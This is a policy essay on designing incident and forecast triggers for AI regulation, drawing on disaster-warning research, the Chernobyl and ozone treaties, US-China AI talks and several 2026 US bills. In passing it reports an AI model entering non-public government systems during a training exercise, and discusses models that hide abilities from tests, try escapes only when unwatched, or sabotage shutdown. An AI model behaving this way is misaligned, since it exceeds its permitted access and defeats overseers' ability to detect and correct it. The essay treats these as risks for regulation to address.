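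Other surveys suggest that believing warnings are inaccurate can reduce compliance. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less willing to respond to a hypothetical warning. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, Japan, found that those who believed flood warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate. There, too, people's beliefs were not significantly related to the warnings' actual record.

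A single mistake may do little harm. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted soon afterwards, which found that most were still willing to follow the system's guidance.

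People can tire of repeated alarms even when the danger is real. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts in 2022. People moved quickly to safety at first but responded less as the war went on, and false alarms did not explain the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that a sustained response could have prevented 8 to 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the later months.

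These results apply only partly to AI regulation. A household can decide whether to shelter, while a developer faces penalties for ignoring a binding rule. Developers also employ people who track how often a regulator is wrong, so they are less likely than tornado survivors to underestimate the number of false alarms. And they have more to gain from disobeying, since a company that ignores a halt may overtake its competitors.

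Unlike households, developers can also respond to false alarms by suing the regulator or lobbying to weaken the rule, so compliance could look perfect until the legislature repeals the law. The Ukrainian study suggests that long or frequent restrictions might cause similar fatigue even if every alarm were true, which is another reason to include a condition for ending the response.

A forecast rule could still be useful if compliance fell somewhat. In the earlier example, the response averted 80 percent of the loss. If its cost stayed the same, the forecast rule would be worse than doing nothing only if that share fell below about 14 percent. The margin would be much smaller for a costlier response.

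### Surveys and consent

Opinion polls often ask whether AI is developing too fast or whether it worries people. A majority that answers yes is unhappy with the present risk, but it has not consented to a particular rule or chosen what should trigger it. Someone who wants slower development might still oppose a halt set off by a compute threshold, or one that delayed a medical tool for a year.

Tolerance for false alarms also depends on the danger. Israelis surveyed by Yagoda-Biran and colleagues were significantly less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. A public that accepts false alarms about AI-assisted biological weapons might not accept as many about hacking.

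The wording of a question can matter just as much. When Lim and colleagues asked how people would react after a false tornado alarm, 58 percent agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44 percent agreed they would be more critical of those warnings. A politician could quote either figure as proof of what the public wants.

A better poll would describe one trigger, its likely false alarms and misses, and who would bear the consequences of each. Even then, majority approval would not be consent from the minority most at risk, or from people in countries the poll did not cover.

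## Which triggers states can agree on

Governments, including some that distrust each other, would have to agree on a trigger to protect people outside the countries where developers work. The most important governments are those of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models.

### What a rival would want to know

Before binding itself to a trigger, a government will want both sides to interpret the signal the same way. It will also want a way to detect cheating and a response that burdens both sides about equally.

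| | Duty to report an incident | Compute limit | Limit on capability or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading of the signal? | Yes for a listed event, such as stolen weights; no for a "serious" one | Yes for the number, but not for how dangerous it is | Rarely, because tests and estimates differ |
| Can a rival check? | Only if the effects cross the border or somebody talks | Largely, for big data centres | Only with access to the other side's models |
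| Similar cost? | Yes, since a message is cheap, though it may be embarrassing | No, the leader gives up more | No, the leader reaches the limit first |

Incident reporting puts the least burden on states, mostly because an incident obliges them only to report it. If an accident obliged a country to halt training, the halt would set that country back a great deal without burdening its rival, so the country would have a strong reason to hide the accident.

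### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on April 28, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

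The convention requires very little. If an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government must promptly tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and then pass on the data it has. The convention sets no radiation level at which the duty begins and provides for no inspections or penalties. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

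Negotiators could also move quickly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject in 1985. Rules on how to run reactors took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties began with a forecast. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to research and data sharing, but not to cuts. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999.

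| | Nuclear accidents | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | April 1986: the explosion | June 1974: the forecast |
| First treaty | September 1986: a duty to notify | March 1985: cooperation on research |
| First treaty to regulate the activity itself | June 1994: general safety duties | September 1987: binding cuts |
| Time from signal to that treaty | 8 years | 13 years |

States reached agreement faster at both steps after the Chernobyl accident, but the forecast led to the stricter treaty. This comparison slightly overstates the accident's effect, because engineers had warned about reactor accidents long before 1986.

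The ozone case is also not a pure example of a forecast trigger. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted this "hole"; the models had forecast gradual thinning around the world. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine from CFCs or unusual winds had caused it. Researchers who had flown instruments through the hole announced their first results two weeks after the signing, and in March 1988 an expert panel confirmed the role of CFCs.

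Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately set the unexplained hole aside and relied on the global forecasts. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still influenced the talks by making precaution more persuasive. Both accounts can be true, because an event can create urgency without appearing in anyone's formal reasoning. The US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, both endorsed international limits in the autumn of 1986. The hole was already well known by then, but CFC sales were also growing again and a new international assessment had forecast serious damage if that growth continued, so the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

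Substitutes made the forecast much easier to act on. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost more than CFCs, so DuPont had reason to want the same limits on its foreign competitors. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. By the earlier formula, the cuts were worthwhile for the US if the forecast had more than a 0.6 percent chance of being right. The same estimate implied that the US would gain even if it acted alone, so it had little need to trust other countries to comply.

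The protocol also let governments start before they were certain. Its parties had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could tighten the cuts for everyone, without each country ratifying the change. In 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought that forward to 1996.

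Supporters of forecast triggers can point out that states agreed to halve consumption before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, though supporters of incident triggers can reply that states agreed to end production only after the proof arrived. The argument for forecast triggers seems stronger, because halving consumption was already far more than states agreed to after Chernobyl. But the case mainly supports forecast triggers when the response is cheap, and nobody has a cheap substitute for frontier AI.

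Air measurements also helped because they can reveal cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions then fell. No comparable measurement could detect an AI training run from another continent.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

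China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement that gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments use different names for the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

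By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They had announced two of the five parts of a complete trigger, a vague signal ("incidents") and a response (sending a message). The threshold, the person who decides and the condition for ending an alert were missing.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong (2026). The report quotes Xi calling for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence. It doesn't mention the incident channel or military AI.

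The American account goes further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

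BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

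### Why incident reporting came first

Trump and Xi can agree to an incident channel without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone. A treaty based on a forecast of catastrophe would have required them to settle that difference first.

A channel also does not affect the race between the two countries. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

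The American and Chinese governments both gain if neither mistakes an accident for an attack. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might have suspected American spies. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other, so one side could misread a technical event this way.

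The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses it. Its staff keep a line open around the clock, and they had specific notices to send from the start because earlier agreements already required the two countries to give notice of certain missile launches. The AI channel does not yet have a list of events that require notice.

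Forecasts have a small place in the talks. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If American and Chinese testers learned to get the same result from the same model, their governments would have a measure both could interpret. This would help them prepare for a capability threshold, though Bessent has not proposed one.

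### Treaties based on compute

Several groups want the two countries to go much further. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring of them. People could keep using existing models. Countries would have to register and monitor any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

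At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could not realistically break the ban alone. But 100 of these clusters working together could do it in 18 days. The limit therefore depends on inspectors finding small clusters that their owners have linked over a network.

The limit is also very low. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, used about 38 times as much compute. The drafters need a wide margin because the compute required to reach a given capability keeps falling. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^24 FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 3.6 × 10^25 today, nearly as much as Llama 3.1 used. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large training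 runs, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. The drafters accept that advances in AI could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a milder system modelled on nuclear treaties. An international agency would check that each country regulates its frontier developers, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and inspectors could run this test without seeing any of the company's work.

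The plan relies on a few firms controlling the chip supply. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the promise of imports may already appeal less to China. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips the US still allows them to buy because they were trying to develop their own. He also thought they were probably many years behind, so imports could remain valuable for some time.

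### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project would rather start with American companies and extend the rules abroad later. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options, which vary greatly in how easily a rival could check them.

| Option | Example | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies spend all their compute on serving customers | That no training is happening |
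| Fixed shares of compute | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | How each company divides its compute |
| Limit on AI that does AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Which model did which work |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month | How likely a catastrophe is |

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best option if regulators could carry it out well, but they admit that it depends on subjective judgments. It is probably the worst option for rival states. American and Chinese assessors could examine the same model and honestly reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and each government would suspect the other's assessors of bias. The example limit of 1 percent a month is also less strict than it sounds, since it adds up to about 11 percent a year.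 A pause is the crudest of the four options and the easiest to verify.

The need for international agreement depends on how long safety research will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US could not slow down long enough by itself. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

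Amodei also wants coordination with China and welcomed the incident channel, but he would keep the export controls and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If safety research needs only a year or two, the American lead might last long enough to finish it, and a treaty would be less urgent. Neither essay can prove how long the research will take, so this dispute also depends on a forecast.

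### Why a leader may refuse

Any limit on development restricts the leading country most. Suppose American companies could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and Chinese companies could manage 2 × 10^26 (both figures are invented). A limit of 10^26 would make the Americans give up 90 percent of their largest possible run and the Chinese 50 percent. At MIRI's limit of 10^24, the two would give up 99.9 and 99.5 percent. A very low limit makes the sacrifices look more equal, but both countries still end up with the same maximum, so the leader loses its whole advantage in scale.

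Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing the leader also slows its followers, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from and fewer new methods to steal. That reduces the leader's loss, but only to the extent that China's progress depends on American work. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest will still prefer export controls, which limit its rival but not itself.

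As dangerous models take less compute to train, a treaty also has to cover smaller runs, which are easier to conceal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that the case for the institutions it proposes would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. It assumes that a frontier run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, which would be nearly impossible to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,600 chips needs only a few megawatts. Outsiders already misjudge how much compute frontier models take, as Kaplan's figures showed.

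Governments can also interpret a forecast to suit their interests. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to believe a forecast of danger, because a halt would help it catch up, while the leading country has a reason to doubt it. The forecast of ozone loss from CFCs was easier to believe because the US government and the largest producer both expected to do well under a treaty.

### Hidden incidents and disputed blame

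Incident triggers don't require states to agree on forecasts, but a government must first admit that an incident happened. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Governments also have reasons to hide disease outbreaks, but sick travellers eventually reveal them to other countries. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a model and contained it a day later, no instrument abroad would detect it.

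The source of an incident may be unclear even when it has foreign victims. The Hugging Face breach was linked to OpenAI only when OpenAI recognised its own models. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, found that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected some state-run influence campaigns, which had produced no signal in any developer's systems. A government will not use a hotline to report its own covert operation, and if the victim raises the matter, it can deny involvement, as countries accused of hacking usually do. A notification duty therefore works best for true accidents, in which neither government wanted the harm.

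A short, agreed list of events to report would help. If it included stolen weights and models that escape their developer's control, a government that stayed silent about either and was later found out would have broken a definite promise. Under the arrangements announced so far, it could say the event was not serious enough to report.

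## Rules that combine both kinds of trigger

A government can require incident reports and also test new models, then act on either kind of evidence or only when the two agree. Several AI safety proposals published in the United States in November 2026 combine incidents with forecasts.

### Acting on either signal or requiring both

The earlier invented example had a base rate of 2 percent, a loss of 1,000, and a response that cost 20 and averted 80 percent of the loss. The forecast rule had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Suppose that half of catastrophes follow a usable warning incident (q = 0.5), and that an equally alarming incident occurs in 3 percent of harmless periods, as before. Suppose also that the two signals are independent within dangerous periods and within harmless ones, so that one going off doesn't change the chance of the other.

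If the regulator acts on either signal, it misses a catastrophe only when both fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of cases. The hit rate is therefore 90 percent. A harmless period passes without an alarm only if neither signal goes off, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.97 = 87.3 percent, so the false-alarm rate is 12.7 percent. The expected cost has three parts:

- hits: 0.02 × 0.9 × 220 = 3.96
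- misses: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.00
- false alarms: 0.98 × 0.127 × 20 = 2.49

These add up to 8.45 per period. If the regulator acts only when both signals go off, the hit rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.3 percent. The cost is then 1.76 + 12.00 + 0.06 = 13.82. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a response that costs 200.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost if the response costs 20 | If it costs 200 |
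|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Forecast alone | 80% | 10% | 9.48 | 30.00 |
| Incident alone | 50% | 3% | 12.79 | 19.88 |
| Either signal | 90% | 12.7% | 8.45 | 34.09 |
| Both signals | 40% | 0.3% | 13.82 | 15.79 |

When the response costs little, acting on either signal is the best rule, and requiring both is worse than relying on just one. When the response costs 200, requiring both is best and acting on either is worst. At that cost, the regulator should act only if the chance of catastrophe is above 25 percent. That chance is 14 percent after a forecast alarm alone and 73 percent when both signals go off.

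### Signals that fail together

The two triggers are unlikely to err independently. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities may also hide misbehaviour in ordinary use, and so evade both triggers. The same company often runs the tests and keeps the records that would reveal an incident, so one careless or dishonest developer can cause both triggers to fail. False alarms can also coincide, for instance if testers who have just read about a breach interpret an ambiguous result as dangerous.

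Suppose incidents still precede half of all catastrophes, but only a quarter of those that the forecast misses. Acting on either signal then catches 85 percent and costs 9.23 per period, so adding the incident trigger to the forecast saves 0.25 instead of 1.03. If incidents precede none of the catastrophes that the forecast misses, the incident trigger adds only false alarms, and the combined rule costs 10.01, more than the forecast alone. The incident trigger has to catch about 17 percent of the forecast's misses to be worth adding.

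A rule that requires both signals can also lose much of its advantage. If every alarming incident in a harmless period came with a false forecast, the rule's false-alarm rate would be 3 percent, ten times the earlier figure.

The two signals don't always fail together. The breaches of 2026 revealed misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, although the company took months to notice it. Regulators could make the signals more independent by having outsiders run the tests and by accepting incident reports from victims and employees as well as developers.

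### Matching the response to the evidence

Under a graduated rule, weak evidence leads to a cheap, reversible response and stronger evidence to a costly one. Suppose the regulator can choose between the response that costs 200 and a lighter one, such as extra testing and monitoring, that costs 5 and averts 30 percent of the loss. It uses the light response when one signal goes off and the heavy response when both do. With independent signals, the expected cost is:

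- catastrophe on the way, both signals: 0.02 × 0.4 × 400 = 3.20
- catastrophe on the way, one signal: 0.02 × 0.5 × 705 = 7.05
- catastrophe on the way, no signal: 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2.00
- false alarms: 0.98 × (0.003 × 200 + 0.124 × 5) = 1.20

The total is 13.45, lower than with only the heavy response when both signals appear (15.79) or only the light response when either appears (15.31). The light response avoids part of the loss from catastrophes that produce only one signal, while false alarms rarely trigger the heavy response.

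The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would make graduated responses possible. It would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

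The main objection to a graduated rule is that stronger proof may never come, or may be the catastrophe itself. The rule is therefore least suitable for a danger that gives only one kind of warning, such as an AI-assisted biological attack with no smaller attack before it. For such dangers, the regulator must be able to impose the heavy response on a very strong forecast alone. A light response can also make officials feel they have dealt with the problem. WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, and most governments then did little for a month.

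### Counting near misses

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that at least once a month from 2011 to 2024, a helicopter set off a collision alarm in an airliner near the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

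Congress began writing a response because more than a decade of near misses had not led to one. The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), an amended aviation safety bill, has sections on reporting "close proximity encounters" and analysing the data. According to Legisletter's summary, *H.R. 7613*, the bill includes a yearly review of helicopter routes, with in-person briefings to Congress if the FAA misses the deadline. Most of the victims' families still wanted tougher requirements to ensure the reforms are completed, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* (2026).

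Counting near misses as incidents reduces missed catastrophes but adds false alarms. In the example with a response that costs 20, catching another 1 percent of catastrophes saves 0.156 per period, and false alarms in another 1 percent of harmless periods cost 0.196. Counting near misses therefore improves an incident rule used alone if it catches at least 1.3 percentage points more catastrophes for each percentage point of false alarms it adds. If the regulator also acts on forecasts, this threshold rises to 5.7 points, because the forecast would have caught most of those catastrophes anyway. So a near miss is usually a better reason for a report or an investigation than for a costly response.

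People may also stop reporting near misses if they expect punishment. If fear of penalties cut q from 50 to 25 percent, the cost of the incident rule would rise from 12.79 to 16.69. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected people in aviation who reported their mistakes and made it an offence not to report them. The protection did not cover accidents or sabotage. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the following year, up from 15, so they had evidently left most incidents unreported before the law.

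AI adds another difficulty, because the model itself may learn to hide reportable behavior. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a federal bill, points out that a developer who has to report every escape from a test environment could train the model not to try, or could accidentally train it to try only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases, so a regulator should not treat a fall in near misses as proof of safety unless outside testers also look for hidden attempts.

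### Fixing the response in advance

AI companies mostly tie their if-then commitments to test results, but a legislature could also set its response to incidents in advance to avoid misses caused by delay. With q = 0.5, the incident rule costs 12.79 if the response averts 80 percent of the loss, but 16.79 if a slow start cuts that to 40 percent.

The US government had no plan prepared when it became worried about a vulnerability involving Anthropic's Fable model, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls. LawAI, a legal research group, takes no position on whether the decision was wise but criticises how the government made it. It says the government seemed surprised, had to "scramble", relied on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. With a prepared response, officials could have acted faster, and Anthropic would have known what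 to expect and how to object.

A response chosen years earlier may not suit the danger that appears, as European governments found with their vaccine contracts in the mild flu pandemic of 2009. Companies can rewrite a commitment that no longer fits, but a law is harder to escape or correct. Lawmakers could make the planned response the default and let a named official depart from it, provided the official publishes the reasons within a few days.

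Courts can provide another check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government intervene when an imminent threat goes beyond existing standards, "subject to prompt judicial review". A judge could quickly correct a false alarm, but the asbestos case shows that a court can also demand more analysis than a regulator can supply.

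### Expiry dates and lifting conditions

If a response ends only when someone shows that the danger has passed, the burden of proof usually stays with the developer. An expiry date moves that burden to the regulator, who has to justify a renewal by showing that the danger continues.

Suppose the response in the example costs 20 because it lasts ten months at 2 a month. With an expiry date after three months, a false alarm costs only 6 if the regulator then lets the response lapse. For the forecast rule, this saves 14 per false alarm, or 0.098 × 14 = 1.37 per period. But if the regulator lets the response lapse when the danger is real, the full loss of 1,000 follows, which adds 786 to the cost. The expiry date is therefore worthwhile only if the regulator makes this mistake in fewer than about 11 percent of true alarms.

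Expiry dates can also fail by letting a measure last too long, if renewal becomes routine. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. A regulator could guard against this by requiring new evidence for each renewal. It could also let a developer end the response early by meeting a published condition, such as passing an independent test.

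ARI's blueprint does the opposite for safety standards, which would "never fall below a level already set". This would prevent companies from lobbying to weaken a standard after the public has lost interest, as Coffee's theory of financial reform predicts they will. It would also make a standard adopted after a false alarm permanent. A federal draft from June 2026 did include an expiry date, but it applied to a limit on state powers rather than to a safety measure. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported.

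### The proposals of November 2026

California published its recommendations on November 18. The next day, members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act and a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three proposals is law. The table breaks down each proposal's emergency powers into the five parts of a trigger. The FRONTIER Act's threshold and response come from the July text.

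| Part | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Incident reports, independent tests, and AI's role in building new models | Incident reports and tests by government evaluators | Incident reports and outside audits |
| Threshold | An "emergency", undefined in the announcement | "Serious and immediate danger", undefined in the announcement | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
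| Who decides | The state, with no agency named | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| Response | Immediate shutdown, or a cap on recursive self-improvement | A halt | Suspending or limiting a model |
| Lifting | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Unclear |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says the California and SAFE thresholds rely on judgment rather than measurement. Judgment has advantages. The World Bank's discretionary fund paid for the Ebola response in Congo when its numerical trigger released no money. But if the law gives no criteria, a developer can't tell what would lead to a shutdown, and an official who hesitates can always say the danger wasn't serious enough. Lawmakers could list some events that automatically count as an emergency and leave the rest to judgment.

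The AI Kill Switch Act shows such a list is possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, developers would have to report unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They would also have to report a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides an ability from monitoring or escapes control, even if no one has been hurt. They would have 15 days to report, which is much too long if the report is supposed to prompt an emergency shutdown.

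California's recommendations combine an incident trigger with two stronger powers. According to the Governor of California, companies would report more incidents and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human input. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work on the proposals with the legislature from January.

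In the example, acting on either signal was the worst rule when the response cost 200, and a shutdown could be very expensive. California would therefore need strong evidence for a long shutdown, though weaker evidence might justify a brief one. The cap is a forecast trigger because it would apply before self-improving AI had hurt anyone. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If the law used that wording as its threshold, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each design. A threshold based on the share of research done by AI would be harder to evade but also harder to measure.

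**The SAFE AI Act.** In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs describes the act's emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger." The phrase covers danger before harm occurs, so the power has a forecast trigger, but "immediate" could exclude a danger that builds over a year. The announcement also promises due process, which could help a company challenge a false alarm.

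The sponsors have since turned the outline into a discussion draft. Under the draft, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, could also require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would have to measure capabilities or inputs to enforce the bounds, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period starts whenever a company finishes a new model.

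The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would lack the new tests and standards that would help show whether it was dangerous. The Secretary would depend more on incidents and on whatever companies chose to disclose, so both kinds of error would be more likely. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, training a model to a given level of ability will take about a fifteenth as much compute by the end of the 18 months.

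The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act used graduated triggers. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, only one of which requires harm. Unlike California's SB 53, this version counts stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so a developer would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports.

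The emergency power has a higher threshold. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no numerical probability. A suspension that cost $100 million and would avert 80 percent of a $1 billion loss would be worthwhile only if the chance of that loss were above 12.5 percent. PolicyRisk puts the maximum civil penalty for violating an emergency order at $10 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the bill's $5 billion threshold for very large developers.

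Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a section-by-section summary of the revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the main federal bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Bureau of AI says the revision would broaden incident reporting to cover critical infrastructure and deception by models, and would add "civil penalties for near misses". That phrase could mean fining a developer for having a near miss or for failing to report one. A fine for having a near miss would give the developer a reason to hide it. Fining developers for failing to report, while protecting those who do, would follow the Danish approach.
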